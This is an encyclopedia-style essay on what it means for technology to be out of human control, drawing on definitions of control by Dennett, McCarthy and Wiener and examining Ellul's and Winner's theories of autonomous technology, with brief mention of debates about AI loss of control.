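# When a technological system is out of human control

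## What it means to control a technological system

A technological system consists of machines together with the people, rules and organisations that make them work. People call such a system "out of control" when it no longer does what they want, whether during a single event or as a lasting condition. A car skidding on ice is out of control for a few seconds, from the moment turning the wheel stops having any effect on where the car goes until the car grips the road again or hits something. The driver knows throughout which way she wants to go. A city's dependence on cars is a lasting condition with no clear starting date. It develops over several decades as homes, shops and offices move to places that only a car can reach. Residents who would prefer to walk to work cannot, even though every driver in the city may be steering well.

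The skidding driver had control a moment earlier, but it is much less clear that anyone ever controlled how the city grew. Some critics similarly argue that people cannot lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) because they never had control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports this argument and adds that even long discussions of losing control seldom explain what control is. This omission matters because philosophers disagree about when a system is out of control. Some think it is enough that the system runs for the sake of efficiency and no longer for anything people want, while others think a system is out of control only when nobody can bring it back.

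Claims about control also differ in the size of the system they describe. A machine is a single device, such as a car or a laptop, and its operator. A network joins many machines to the organisations that run them. Road traffic, for example, joins cars and traffic lights to fuel companies, insurers and a licensing office. A society, taken as a technological system, is all of its networks and the habits and laws that have grown up around them.

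Having control at one level of a system implies little about control at another. In a traffic jam, every driver can control their own car, but none can clear the road. If a locomotive's brake fails and it crashes, a railway can still keep its timetable because signallers send the other trains around the wreck. Chin and colleagues make the latter point more generally: losing control at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. They also classify controllers by scale, as individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, or humanity. The scale of the controller is separate from the size of the thing controlled, since one person may try to control a whole network and a government may try to control a single machine.

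### Control as a capacity

The professions that use the word most give it narrow meanings. For a military officer, control is authority over what subordinate units do. For a manager it is the work of getting staff to carry out a strategy, and for a control engineer it means making some output behave as desired by manipulating an input. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more general definition in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. (Chin and colleagues do without a B, and define control as the ability to set goals and reach them.)

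For example, suppose A is a householder and B is the temperature of a room, which the heater can hold anywhere between 12 and 26 degrees on a winter day. Those temperatures are B's normal states. The householder sets the thermostat to 20. It reads 17, so it switches the heater on until the reading reaches 20. If someone opens a window and the reading falls, the heater comes back on. The householder controls the temperature because turning the dial would also bring the room to 15 or 24 if the householder preferred that. If the thermostat were jammed at 20, the householder would not control the temperature, even on days when they wanted it to be 20. Control does not require that the room be able to reach 45 degrees, because 45 is outside the range of normal states.

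The definition is open to abuse because it depends on what counts as "normal". If the heater deteriorates until it can reach only 14 degrees, someone could call 12 to 14 degrees the new normal range and claim that the householder is still fully in control. A city council could likewise claim full control of its city by counting only car-dependent arrangements as normal states. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to set the normal range beforehand, on some basis other than what the controller can currently achieve.

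The computer scientist John McCarthy thought Dennett had left the word "can" too vague. *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (McCarthy, 1988) gives a more exact version, which he and a co-author had worked out in 1969 for finite automata, idealised machines that pass from one definite state to another. One automaton can put another into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals along its output lines would have that result, whether or not it ever sends that sequence. On this reading, control is a capacity, so a householder who leaves the dial alone all winter still has control.

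However, a suitable sequence may exist without anyone knowing it. A burglar standing at a safe can open it in McCarthy's sense, because some series of turns of the dial would work, but nobody would say that the burglar controls the safe. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), illustrated the same problem with a medical comparison in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine could similarly have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it. In the heated room, a stuck sensor prevents control just as a broken heater does.

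Later cyberneticians built this requirement into the definition of control. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control in Terms of Statements and Commands*, C controls S if C receives statements from S and sends commands to S, as a driver watches the road and turns the wheel. In this account, the controller may change the system in any way, even destroy it, but the system affects the controller only by changing what the controller perceives. This describes thermostats and cars well enough but fits cities badly, because a road network changes where residents live, what they own and how far they are willing to travel, as well as what they see of the traffic.

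People often mistake other relations, especially causation, for control. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes the two using the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot alter its path after firing. The pilot of a remotely controlled aircraft can keep correcting its course as long as the radio link holds.

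Influence is also not enough for control. A guest who can only open windows affects a room's temperature but cannot choose it. Some theorists think that influence is all anyone can ever have over a whole society. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that social systems reproduce themselves by a logic of their own, so an outsider can disturb such a system but never command it. If they are right, every society is permanently out of everyone's control, and the phrase no longer distinguishes one society from another. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's own advice, to observe how a system works and then shape its conditions, describes much of what control amounts to in practice. That seems correct as far as it goes. A central bank gives no orders to borrowers when it raises interest rates, yet it often lowers inflation. But getting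 one result indirectly is much less than being able to reach any state one wants, and the reply does not show that anyone can do that with a society.

Prediction is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Astronomers can predict the time of tomorrow's sunrise but cannot change it, while the householder controls the temperature without knowing when somebody will next open a window. Wiener linked the two more closely. He reported that checkers programs, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could use tactics that nobody had foreseen to beat the people who had written them, and he concluded that the programs had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers. On Dennett's definition, whether the programmer still had control depends on which states one has in mind, because he could no longer choose who won but could still stop the game.

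Ownership is the easiest of these to separate from control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, a 2019 blog essay, retells the story of Jessica, a teenager with an old laptop that she cannot afford to protect and barely understands. By the end, intruders are recording her through its camera, microphone and keyboard without her knowledge. Jessica owns the laptop but does not control it, even though it is under human control the whole time.

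### Means, effects and direction

If asked who controls technology, most people would probably give some form of the instrumental view, which holds that technology is a means and people choose the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* comes close to this view when it describes technology as all the fabricated means that people use for practical ends, along with the ways of devising and making them. The view fits well with optimism about technology. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) presented technology as the road to human flourishing, and Karl Marx, as the encyclopedia reads him, did not condemn the steam engine for the vices of the economy that used it. People who hold the instrumental view would attribute every loss of control to a fault that someone should repair or a bad choice that someone made.

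Technological determinism is the claim that technology shapes society. In its strong form, a society's machines determine its institutions. Marx, for example, remarked that the hand mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam mill the industrial capitalist, though scholars dispute whether he was a determinist. In a weaker form, machines influence a society's direction, but law, custom and money affect how people adopt them and therefore how strong that influence is. The autonomy of technology is the claim that technology develops by its own standards, so nobody chooses its course. Its best-known defender is the French writer Jacques Ellul.

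Definitions of technological determinism often combine the claim that technology follows its own logic with the claim that it shapes society. Either can be true without the other. Determinism concerns only the second claim, while the first is about autonomy, or whether anyone decides what technology becomes.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) illustrates determinism without autonomy. Its imaginary country has banned all machines, and made owning one a capital crime, because its people are convinced that steady technical improvement might produce a race of machines that would replace humankind. If they are right, technology has enormous power over society, yet this society has chosen technology's course by halting it. There would be autonomy without determinism if every watchmaker added a function each year because its rivals did. After two decades, watches would have twenty extra functions,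 a total that no firm or customer had chosen, but people would work, vote and marry exactly as before.

Large effects are therefore poor evidence of lost control. A government may build motorways in order to create suburbs, and succeed. Autonomy is more relevant but still not conclusive, because it describes how a technology has developed, whereas control is a capacity. Nobody has directed the development of the wristwatch so far, but somebody might be able to. For example, a regulator might cap the number of functions next year. One of the main disputes is whether such a possibility is enough to show that a system is not out of control.

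The instrumental view also has a difficulty, which Wiener saw early. He warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Neither a faulty machine nor a perverse choice of goal explains this result, since nothing in the factory has broken and the owner chose the goal himself. It is unclear whether he has lost control of the factory, because he could have stopped the line at any time during those six months if he had known he should.

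### What a verdict has to state

Whether the bottle factory was out of control depends on how one defines the factory, control and the owner's purposes, and on the period considered. Any judgment about whether a technological system is out of control has to specify which system it concerns, whose control is at issue, which purposes count, and what period it covers.

In the city that depends on cars, the answer depends on which system is meant. Drivers control the individual cars, so the argument that the system is out of control has to be about the network of roads, employers, shops and housing. The answer also depends on whose control is meant. One resident can change almost nothing about that network, while the city council can move bus lanes and rewrite planning rules, and a national government can tax fuel. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative in this way, so one group may have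 control while another has lost it in the same situation. They also allow organisations to count as controllers. In their functional sense, a corporation "wants" profit if it sets that goal and pursues it, which doesn't require it to be conscious.

Purposes are harder to identify. Commuters want fast roads and parents want quiet ones, and the same person may want both at different times of day. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* quotes the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who wrote in 1973 that a pluralistic society has no indisputable public good. The claim that the city's traffic defies "human purposes" is therefore vague until we specify whose purposes we mean, and whether we mean their current purposes or those they would endorse on reflection. Drivers who have never known anything else, for example, may want wider roads, but might want something different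 after a year in a city with good trams.

Judging whether someone controls a system requires a deadline, as McCarthy's analysis of "can" did. The council cannot end the city's dependence on cars by Friday, but it might by 2050. Wiener thought mismatched time scales cause trouble whichever side is faster. At one extreme, a driver may hit a wall before she perceives that she needs to brake. At the other, he thought, science grows so slowly that fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so a single scientist sees only a small part of the process he serves. Councillors who hold office for four years and manage a road network that took sixty years to build are more like the scientist. They may have all the powers they need but leave office before the first results appear.

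## Ellul's technological society

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a sociologist and historian at the University of Bordeaux, denied that anyone has the kind of power over technology as a whole that a city council has over its roads. In *The Technological Society* (1964; first published in French in 1954), he wrote of the modern technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". He described whole societies, both capitalist and communist, in which ministers and engineers, as well as ordinary citizens, lack control. The human purpose that mattered most to Ellul was a free personal and spiritual life, which he thought many people had stopped asking for.

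Ellul's central term is technique, the totality of rationally chosen methods that aim at the greatest efficiency in every field. Assembly lines, filing systems, advertising campaigns and tested methods for teaching children to read are all technique. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a sociologist's account of Ellul's work, divides technique into physical technology, formal organisation and a goal-oriented way of thinking. Elwell adds that the word confused English readers, and that the publisher changed the title of Ellul's book because the word translates badly. The term is so broad that a country could scrap half its machines and still be a technological society in Ellul's sense, if officials planned the scrapping by calculation.

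### Older techniques

Every society has had methods for getting things done. Ellul argued that until about the eighteenth century these methods were limited in ways they no longer are. Before then, people applied them to only a few activities, such as farming, building and war. They had few tools for each job, and workers made up for poor tools with skill. Methods also spread slowly, because each one fitted the customs of a particular place, and a community could reject them.

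Suppose a village reaps its grain with sickles, and a traveller describes the scythe, which cuts faster. The village may refuse the scythe because the sickle leaves long stubble for the animals, or because the whole village reaps together and likes doing so. Ellul thought that a technological society would adopt the scythe anyway because it is faster.

This contrast is probably too sharp. The Domesday Book, a survey of England made in 1086, lists more than 5,000 watermills, so at least one labour-saving device had spread across a medieval kingdom. Ellul could accept much of this, since he needed only to show that people used to put other considerations ahead of efficiency more often than they do now. But a difference of degree is weaker support for his conclusion that modern technique follows its own laws.

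### The six characteristics

Ellul gave modern technique six characteristics, one of which is automatism. He held that once engineers have measured two methods and found one more efficient, nobody really chooses between them, any more than somebody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. In his view, surgeons likewise perform a new operation once they are able to. The person who appears to decide is only recording a result, which a machine could do as well.

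The comparison with numbers works only after people have agreed what to measure. An operation may add six months to a patient's life but leave her in bed for all of them. Whether it is better than no operation depends on what one counts as output, so efficiency may not be an independent standard. Ellul also admitted that capitalist firms sometimes hold back a better machine because it would not pay. He treated this as an obstacle to technique, but it could equally be evidence that profit determines which machines firms use.

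Automatism explains why people adopt the efficient method, while self-augmentation explains why there is always another one to adopt. Thousands of technicians make small improvements, and no single inventor or plan is essential to the result. Problems also lead to new technology. Elwell points out that the car industry's success stimulated materials science and logistics, while the pollution and congestion that cars caused created a need for further inventions.

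Ellul added that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation and that it grows geometrically, like compound interest. New techniques come largely from combining old ones. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs. However, most combinations are useless, and someone has to fund trials of the rest. Irreversibility is doubtful too, at least for single techniques. Airlines carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped. Ellul could reply that his law was about a civilisation's whole stock of techniques, which kept growing.

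Ellul argued that people cannot limit techniques to good uses. His reason is monism, the claim that techniques have the same character everywhere and form a single whole. In his view, a driver who runs over an enemy has committed a crime, not found another use for the car. He held that the real use of a technique is the one efficiency requires, and that its consequences are unavoidable. For example, police who want to be sure of catching criminals have to watch everyone. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* concludes that learning to use a particular technique "rightly" hardly matters, because one can interpret each technique only as part of the whole.

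If monism is right, the instrumental view that technology is a means and people choose the ends is wrong. But the police example does not establish monism. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the British practice of keeping the DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. The authorities later deleted more than a million profiles and went on using DNA to catch criminals. They gave up some efficiency for privacy, which is the kind of selection that monism rules out.

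The links between techniques are a more concrete reason to think that they form a whole. Ellul's example was cotton. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could keep up with, a problem that Edmund Cartwright's power loom addressed. Larger mills needed more capital, better transport and new methods of organisation. Each step made the next one useful, but the next step hardly followed automatically. The jenny came some thirty years after the shuttle, and Britain had more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1800.

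Linking techniques together also makes them harder to change separately. In *The Technological System* (1980), a sequel published in French in 1977, Ellul illustrates this with an example from Georges Seurat, a French writer on technology transfer. In the old factory, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one did not affect the others. In the new factory, a single large machine performs each stage, and material flows continuously from one to the next. The manager of the old factory could replace one workshop while the rest kept running, but the manager of the new one has to stop the whole line.

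Ellul's claim of universalism is that technique spreads to every country, and within each country to every activity, including teaching, sport and leisure, so people have nowhere to go to escape it. One of his examples was the cinema. A man who has made no real decision at work all day spends two hours imagining himself as the hero of a film and goes home soothed. The film relieves the discontent that might have made him resist.

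Ellul inferred the last characteristic, autonomy, from the others. If people adopt whatever is efficient, if techniques multiply without a plan and require one another, and if nobody can choose among their uses or live outside them, then technique "maps its own route", a phrase Elwell quotes from the 1977 book.

### Autonomy from politics and autonomy from morality

The claim that technique is autonomous combines two ideas. Practical autonomy means that politics and economics do not determine how technique develops. Moral autonomy means that technique is not subject to outside judgment, so only technical criteria count for or against a method.

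Technique could have either kind of autonomy without the other. A government might direct every laboratory in the country and care only about output per hour, in which case technique would have moral autonomy but no practical autonomy. Technique would have only practical autonomy if everyone condemned a weapon on moral grounds but no authority could stop its development.

Ellul based his case for practical autonomy on the similarity of rival regimes. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property but built the same kinds of dams, factories and planning offices. He concluded that technique drives political and economic change, and that politicians mostly approve what technicians tell them is necessary.

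Elwell, who admires Ellul, thinks Ellul plays down the part that governments and companies have in starting innovations. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, because it needed ballistic calculations for its artillery. The Defense Department later paid for the Arpanet, the network from which the internet developed. Governments and companies also shaped early printing in Europe, where print shops were businesses in search of customers, and church and state used them for their own ends. Ellul could correctly answer that the army needed the calculations only because it already had the guns, but ENIAC also depended on the army having an enemy to fight and money to spend.

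These cases count against the claim that technique is the prime mover, but they are consistent with the more modest claim that nobody chose where the process led. The officers who ordered ENIAC, for example, wanted firing tables and were not trying to bring computers into people's homes.

Moral autonomy is easiest to see in how people treat non-technical reasons. If a resident objects to a motorway because the valley is beautiful, planners will probably tell her that beauty is a matter of taste, but they will listen if she can show that the road will cost more than it saves. Ellul found the same pattern among people who wanted to give technology better goals. Jacques Aventur, for example, proposed to classify human needs scientifically so that techniques could serve them. Ellul objected that this method would recognise only calculable needs and leave everything else to "the sphere of dreams".

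Still, some moral judgments do bind technicians. Doctors could learn faster if they experimented on people without their consent, but since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, medicine has increasingly forbidden this for reasons unrelated to efficiency. In many hospitals consent may have become just another form to sign, as a follower of Ellul may say, but the rule still stops experiments that would yield useful results. Technique's moral autonomy is therefore at most a tendency.

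### Did nuclear power have to pass through the bomb?

Ellul's best-known example is the atomic bomb. Many people in the 1950s hoped for nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons. Ellul replied that research had to go through the bomb first, because the bomb was the simplest application of atomic energy. He wrote that an industrial reactor posed all the bomb's problems and more. In 1960 the French politician Jacques Soustelle said of the bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. Ellul thought this remark summed up the whole of technical evolution.

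This is wrong as engineering. A bomb needs highly concentrated fissile material and a way to bring it together almost instantly, before the reaction blows it apart, whereas a reactor needs a slow reaction that operators can hold steady for months, and some reactors run on natural uranium. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb test, and the plutonium for that test came from later reactors. Canada had a small reactor running by September 1945 and was generating nuclear electricity in 1962, without ever building a bomb.

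Ellul's claim is more accurate about who funded the early development of nuclear power. Fermi's reactor was part of the American bomb project. Calder Hall, the British power station that opened in 1956, produced plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. Canada's nuclear programme grew out of wartime cooperation with Britain and the United States. Without the bomb, nuclear power would almost certainly have come later.

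It may not have been inevitable that the bomb came before nuclear power. In May 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris applied for patents on producing energy from uranium, and for one on explosives. The German invasion broke up their work a year later. Going to war is a political act, and war explains why the bomb came first at least as well as any law of technique does.

Soustelle's remark is partly right. The American project began because physicists feared a German bomb, so the possibility that someone else could build the weapon became a reason to build it. But some governments resisted this pressure. Sweden had the means to build a bomb but chose to abandon its work on one in the 1960s, and South Africa built six and then chose to dismantle them. If Ellul's claim of automatism were correct, neither would have happened.

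### A system without feedback

By 1977 Ellul was also arguing that the technological system as a whole lacks feedback, so that when it causes harm, it does not change at the point where the harm began. Feedback is the return of information about a result to the device that produced it, as when a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Ellul knew that machines were full of it. *The Technological Society* quotes the writer Pierre de Latil on automatic pilots, in which a deviation from the course itself causes the correction. *The Technological System* describes the new factory as having information circuits at every stage, many of them ending in a single control room.

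Ellul thought that industrial societies compensate for their problems without removing the cause, like a householder who finds a room too hot, leaves the heater running and installs an air conditioner. The room may then stay at 20 degrees, but both machines are running and the electricity bill has doubled. In the same way, engineers build a ring road when traffic congests a town, and another industry sells relaxation to people exhausted by work. Each remedy may solve the problem it was meant for, but it also adds to the system that made it necessary.

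The missing feedback would have to come from people looking at the system's results and deciding to stop. Ellul doubted that they could do this, because education, advertising and entertainment prepare them to want what the system supplies. His argument therefore depends heavily on universalism, because if some people can still judge the system by other standards and act on their judgment, there is feedback, however slow.

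The response to ozone depletion suggests that governments can sometimes address the source of a technological problem instead of only treating its effects. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases.

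Ellul could reply that the treaty is itself a further technique, and that some of the replacement gases heat the climate. But governments responded to that discovery too, agreeing in 2016 to phase those gases down. Feedback did exist, though it was poor: the first correction took thirteen years, and the ozone over Antarctica will not recover fully for decades. It also worked on a single family of chemicals with a few large producers and available substitutes. It is less clear that anything similar could correct a society's general preference for efficiency.

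### Who decides?

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt objected in 1987 that technology cannot be autonomous because only people make decisions. Every reactor, for example, exists because people proposed and funded it. In Pitt's view, those who fear technology really fear what other people will do with it, and blaming technology excuses those people from responsibility.

Pitt is right that only people decide, but Ellul's automatism does not require denying this, because it is a claim about how they decide. A factory manager might dislike a new machine because it makes the work dull. If she refuses it, her costs stay high and the owners replace her with someone who will buy it. Her decision is real, but it has little effect on which machine the factory ends up with. Listing the people who decided therefore does not show that any of them could have changed the outcome.

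This reply has a weakness, because the pressure on the manager comes from competition. A monopoly or a state enterprise might let her keep the old machine. Pitt could then say that markets explain the pressure, and that laws can change markets. Ellul would answer that communist managers faced production targets and behaved in much the same way. They would then disagree about whether any workable economy could relieve the pressure, and pointing out that people make decisions does not settle that question.

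A related complaint is that Ellul treated technique, an abstraction, as an agent. Reason's *The Technological Society*, a review of Ellul's book of the same name, calls technique his "devil-word" and describes it as an invisible web that holds modern people enthralled. Ellul does write this way in the passage that Elwell quotes, where he calls technology an "organism" that tends towards self-determination. But elsewhere in the same book he warns that comparing the automated factory to a body with a brain is only a simile and that the factory is not alive in any way.

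Abstractions can be legitimate in an explanation if they can be restated in concrete terms. An economist who says that inflation destroyed people's savings can restate the point in terms of shopkeepers who raised prices. Ellul's automatism and linking can likewise be restated in terms of managers, mills and yarn. His claim that technique refuses moral judgment is harder to restate this way, because engineers and officials are the ones who refuse it, and not all of them do.

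One of Elwell's modern examples has the same difficulty. He takes social media algorithms to show the autonomy of technique because, once created, they optimise themselves to hold users' attention. But he also says that their programmed goal is clicks or time on the platform. A company set that goal because it earns advertising revenue, and it could set another. The example shows a business pursuing its own purposes at the expense of its users', which is a different complaint from Ellul's.

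### Can the thesis fail?

Environmental movements seem to offer direct evidence against Ellul. If technique were autonomous, one would expect a finished power station to run. In November 1978, however, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up the completed Zwentendorf nuclear power station, and it has never produced nuclear electricity.

A defender of Ellul would point out that Austria then built a coal-fired station nearby, and its people went on using more electricity. On this view, the voters changed the fuel but left the system in place. The same defence applies to Germany and France. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Engineers in these countries have the same technical knowledge, so politics must account for much of the difference. Yet all three countries want abundant electricity, and none has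 seriously considered doing without it.

Ellul's thesis becomes easier to defend as it becomes more general. Technique does not determine which power stations a country runs. It may lead every rich country to want a great deal of power, but people also like warm houses, and this explains the demand without the thesis.

Ellul's method makes his argument harder to test. He begins *The Technological System* by reviewing other writers' names for modern society and arguing that each describes something that depends on technology. Consumer society depends on advertising, which is a set of techniques, and bureaucracy depends on techniques of organisation. Once the term covers every organised way of doing anything, every social change involves technology. His account of work has a similar weakness. According to Elwell, workers often say that they are satisfied, and Ellul took this to mean that they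 had adapted by going numb. Complaints would also have supported his view. He did rely on psychological studies and allowed for exceptions, so the claim can be tested to some extent, but not by asking workers whether they are satisfied.

Large theories may deserve a looser test, such as whether the world has moved in the direction they describe. Elwell applies this test and concludes that Ellul's account has held up well over sixty years, citing the growth of large organisations, surveillance and propaganda based on social science. These trends are real, but Max Weber described the spread of calculation and bureaucracy half a century before Ellul, and Elwell himself treats technique as a version of Weber's idea. Ellul's distinctive claim is that nobody can redirect the process. Bureaucracy would be expected to grow if that were true, but also if most people had simply preferred the results.

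### Was Ellul a determinist?

Elwell says academics commonly accuse Ellul of technological determinism, and sentences like the one about vanity help explain why. But in a foreword to the American edition, Ellul wrote that his forecast would prove wrong if a general war destroyed technological society, if God intervened, or if enough people became aware of the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decided to upset the course of events. He said the trends he described would become inevitable only if people gave up their responsibilities.

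Many readers see Ellul as a dialectical writer, one who holds two opposed truths together without reducing either to the other. He was a Protestant lay theologian as well as a sociologist, and he wrote books on Christian freedom as counterparts to his books on society. In his sociology he describes necessity as starkly as possible, and in his theology he calls on people to resist it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* takes this view and finds it "unjust and superficial" to call him a doomsayer. His work on propaganda fits the same pattern. According to Elwell, he wanted to convince people that they were vulnerable, because those who think they are immune do not defend themselves.

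This reading explains the foreword better than the determinist one, but it does not make the sociology more accurate. Critics can fairly point out exaggeration even when a writer uses it to wake people up. The reading also leaves it partly unclear what form resistance could take. The International Jacques Ellul Society holds that particular choices no longer matter much and that only a global change in habits or values would be enough. Yet Ellul acted as though some particular choices did matter. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against a state plan to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism.

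If the foreword is sincere, Ellul's society is still controllable in at least one sense. Under John McCarthy's analysis of "can", people can achieve a result if some sequence of actions would bring it about, and Ellul described one in which enough people see the danger and refuse to go along. But no minister or company could carry it out for them. Millions of people would have to act together, which they have no means of doing, and many of them like their cars and televisions.

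## Winner's account of technology that nobody directs

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took Ellul's book as his starting point but defended a weaker claim. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) argues that technology can be out of control even though it has no will or direction of its own. It is enough that many people make separate decisions and nobody chooses the combined result. In the same way, a crowd can crush someone against a barrier even though no one in it means any harm.

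This claim is easier to defend than Ellul's because it doesn't assume that a law drives technology forward. Winner writes mainly about networks, such as railways and electricity supply, and how a society changes around them. The purposes that matter in his account are those the public had, or thought it had, when it adopted these networks.

### The loss of mastery

People complain that something is out of control only if they expected to control it. Winner traces this expectation to three beliefs about tools: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is neutral, so whether it helps or harms depends on how they use it. He thought modern experience had weakened all three beliefs.

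Winner's example for knowledge is repair. When a complicated machine breaks down, most people have to call a specialist, who knows just as little as they do about machines outside her own field. For control, he points to networks so large that engineers had to add another layer of technology to coordinate them. For neutrality, he cites Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, who found that enormous technical systems could not do what their designers had built them to do, such as win a war.

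These examples are weak evidence of lost control. A driver who cannot repair her gearbox can still steer, and her ignorance matters only if no mechanic will do what she asks. McNamara could not control the enemy in Vietnam, but the American bombers mostly flew where their crews sent them. The loss of mastery explains why people feel that technology is out of their control, but the feeling could be mistaken.

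### Drift

Winner draws on Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who began to replace skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles in the 1960s. A schoolteacher had brought the first machine to the area for fishing trips. Snowmobiles let herders round up the deer in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their herds, and the tame animals went wild. The herds also produced fewer calves, possibly because the high-speed roundups strained pregnant females. Families needed cash to buy and run the machines, and many had to sell their deer and give up herding, so a community of near equals soon became unequal.

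The herders chose the snowmobile because it made their work faster, but none of them chose its other effects. Winner calls this kind of change "drift" when it happens across a whole society. People introduce many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. This can happen even if everyone still controls their own tools. Drift is also hard to oppose politically, because people organise to defend their interests only after they notice the damage, which may by then be irreversible.

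Winner thought people were partly to blame for this ignorance. Officials could have foreseen that cities would get louder and limited the noise before it became a danger to health. Children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious question. Winner argued that industrial societies expect a new technology to do more than its inventors intended. They count on the pleasant surprises and put up with the unpleasant ones for the sake of progress, so he described the side effects as "not not intended".

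An obvious objection is that drift also happens outside technology. English lost most of its case endings without anyone deciding it should, and markets and cities have changed for centuries with nobody in charge. If drift is enough to put a system out of control, then languages, markets and cities have always been out of control, and Winner has described social life in general rather than a problem with technology.

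Winner knew that this uncertainty was old, and he quotes the Athenian statesman Solon's warning that nobody can tell at the start of an action how it will end. He argues, among other things, that people expect to choose and control technologies, whereas few expect to control English. That expectation explains why people are disappointed when technology drifts, but whether a system is under control cannot depend on what people expect of it.

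Winner's better answer is that some consequences are unforeseeable, while others, such as city noise, are foreseeable and people let them happen anyway. Only the unforeseeable ones are unavoidable in all human action. A modern city council can limit noise, whereas no authority in medieval England had the means to preserve case endings. Winner could also accept part of the objection, since he describes how one rational plan after another for the American city has had results that nobody wanted.

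If control is a capacity, however, a council that could have limited the noise but did nothing still had control over it. Winner therefore also needs to explain why people who notice where they are drifting cannot easily change course.

### The technological imperative

One such reason is that technologies need other technologies to work. Winner calls this the technological imperative. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. New technologies can also create shortages, as when hearts became scarce only after surgeons learned to transplant them.

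Ellul had also argued that techniques require one another. Winner's version is that if people want a certain result and have chosen a certain means to it, they must supply everything that the means requires. They can in principle give up the result or choose another means, but this gets harder as they come to depend on what they have chosen. For example, once a population relies on electricity to cook, light its homes and run its hospitals, anyone who opposes the next power station will seem malicious or insane.

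Winner compares adopting a technology to having a child because both commit people to a long series of further actions. Parents know that they will have to feed the child, but people who adopt a new technology often learn only later what it requires, so even a careful choice may be partly uninformed. A commitment that people understood when they made it, such as a mortgage, restricts them but is not a loss of control, so the imperative is more troubling when people did not know what they were agreeing to.

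Some of a technology's requirements also remain after people stop wanting the technology. Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia article, also titled *Autonomous Technology*, gives the example of nuclear power stations, which make it necessary to store nuclear waste. Germany has closed all its reactors, but it still has to keep the waste safe for many thousands of years. German governments can decide where to put the waste and how to guard it, but they can no longer choose to have none.

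### Reverse adaptation

Under the imperative, people keep their original purposes but must do more to achieve them. Reverse adaptation, which Winner defines as adjusting human ends to match the available means, changes the purposes themselves. One of his examples is the College Board, which runs entrance tests for American universities. The tests were meant to measure education but had begun to determine what it consisted of. A computer marked them, so they used multiple-choice questions and could not measure how well a student wrote. Students spent much of their last year at school practising for them. An official of the testing organisation warned that if the tests did not require writing, schools would not value it and teachers would not ask for it.

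The College Board could try to correct this, and in 2005 it added an essay to its main test, but it largely dropped the essay in 2021.

Winner thought that reverse adaptation was strongest in large networks. A company that has spent billions on equipment cannot easily cope with customers who change their minds or voters who want something else. Its managers therefore try to control these uncertainties. They buy their suppliers or sign long contracts so that they no longer depend on the market. They gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. They use advertising to create demand for whatever their equipment can produce, and they may announce a crisis that only more equipment can solve. Winner noticed that American power companies were spending millions to advertise luxury electrical appliances while warning the public of an energy shortage.

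An organisation that has achieved its purpose may also look for a new one. After NASA landed astronauts on the moon, its leaders proposed a space shuttle, missions to other planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the argument for each was that the country should not break up such a capable team, so it had to find the team something to do.

But the public did not always accept what these organisations wanted. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. Winner also mentions the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971. He presents reverse adaptation as a hypothesis about how large networks increasingly behave, and suggests that someone might test it by working out how much of the federal budget it explains. He did not do this himself, and his NASA and airliner examples suggest that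 elected politicians could still refuse what such organisations wanted.

Even so, reverse adaptation is a problem for the most obvious test of control, whether people get what they want from a system. By that test, a householder whose thermostat is jammed at 20 degrees is in control if the manufacturer's advertisements have persuaded her that 20 is the healthiest temperature. Dennett's definition avoids this mistake. It counts her as not in control, because she could not have any other temperature.

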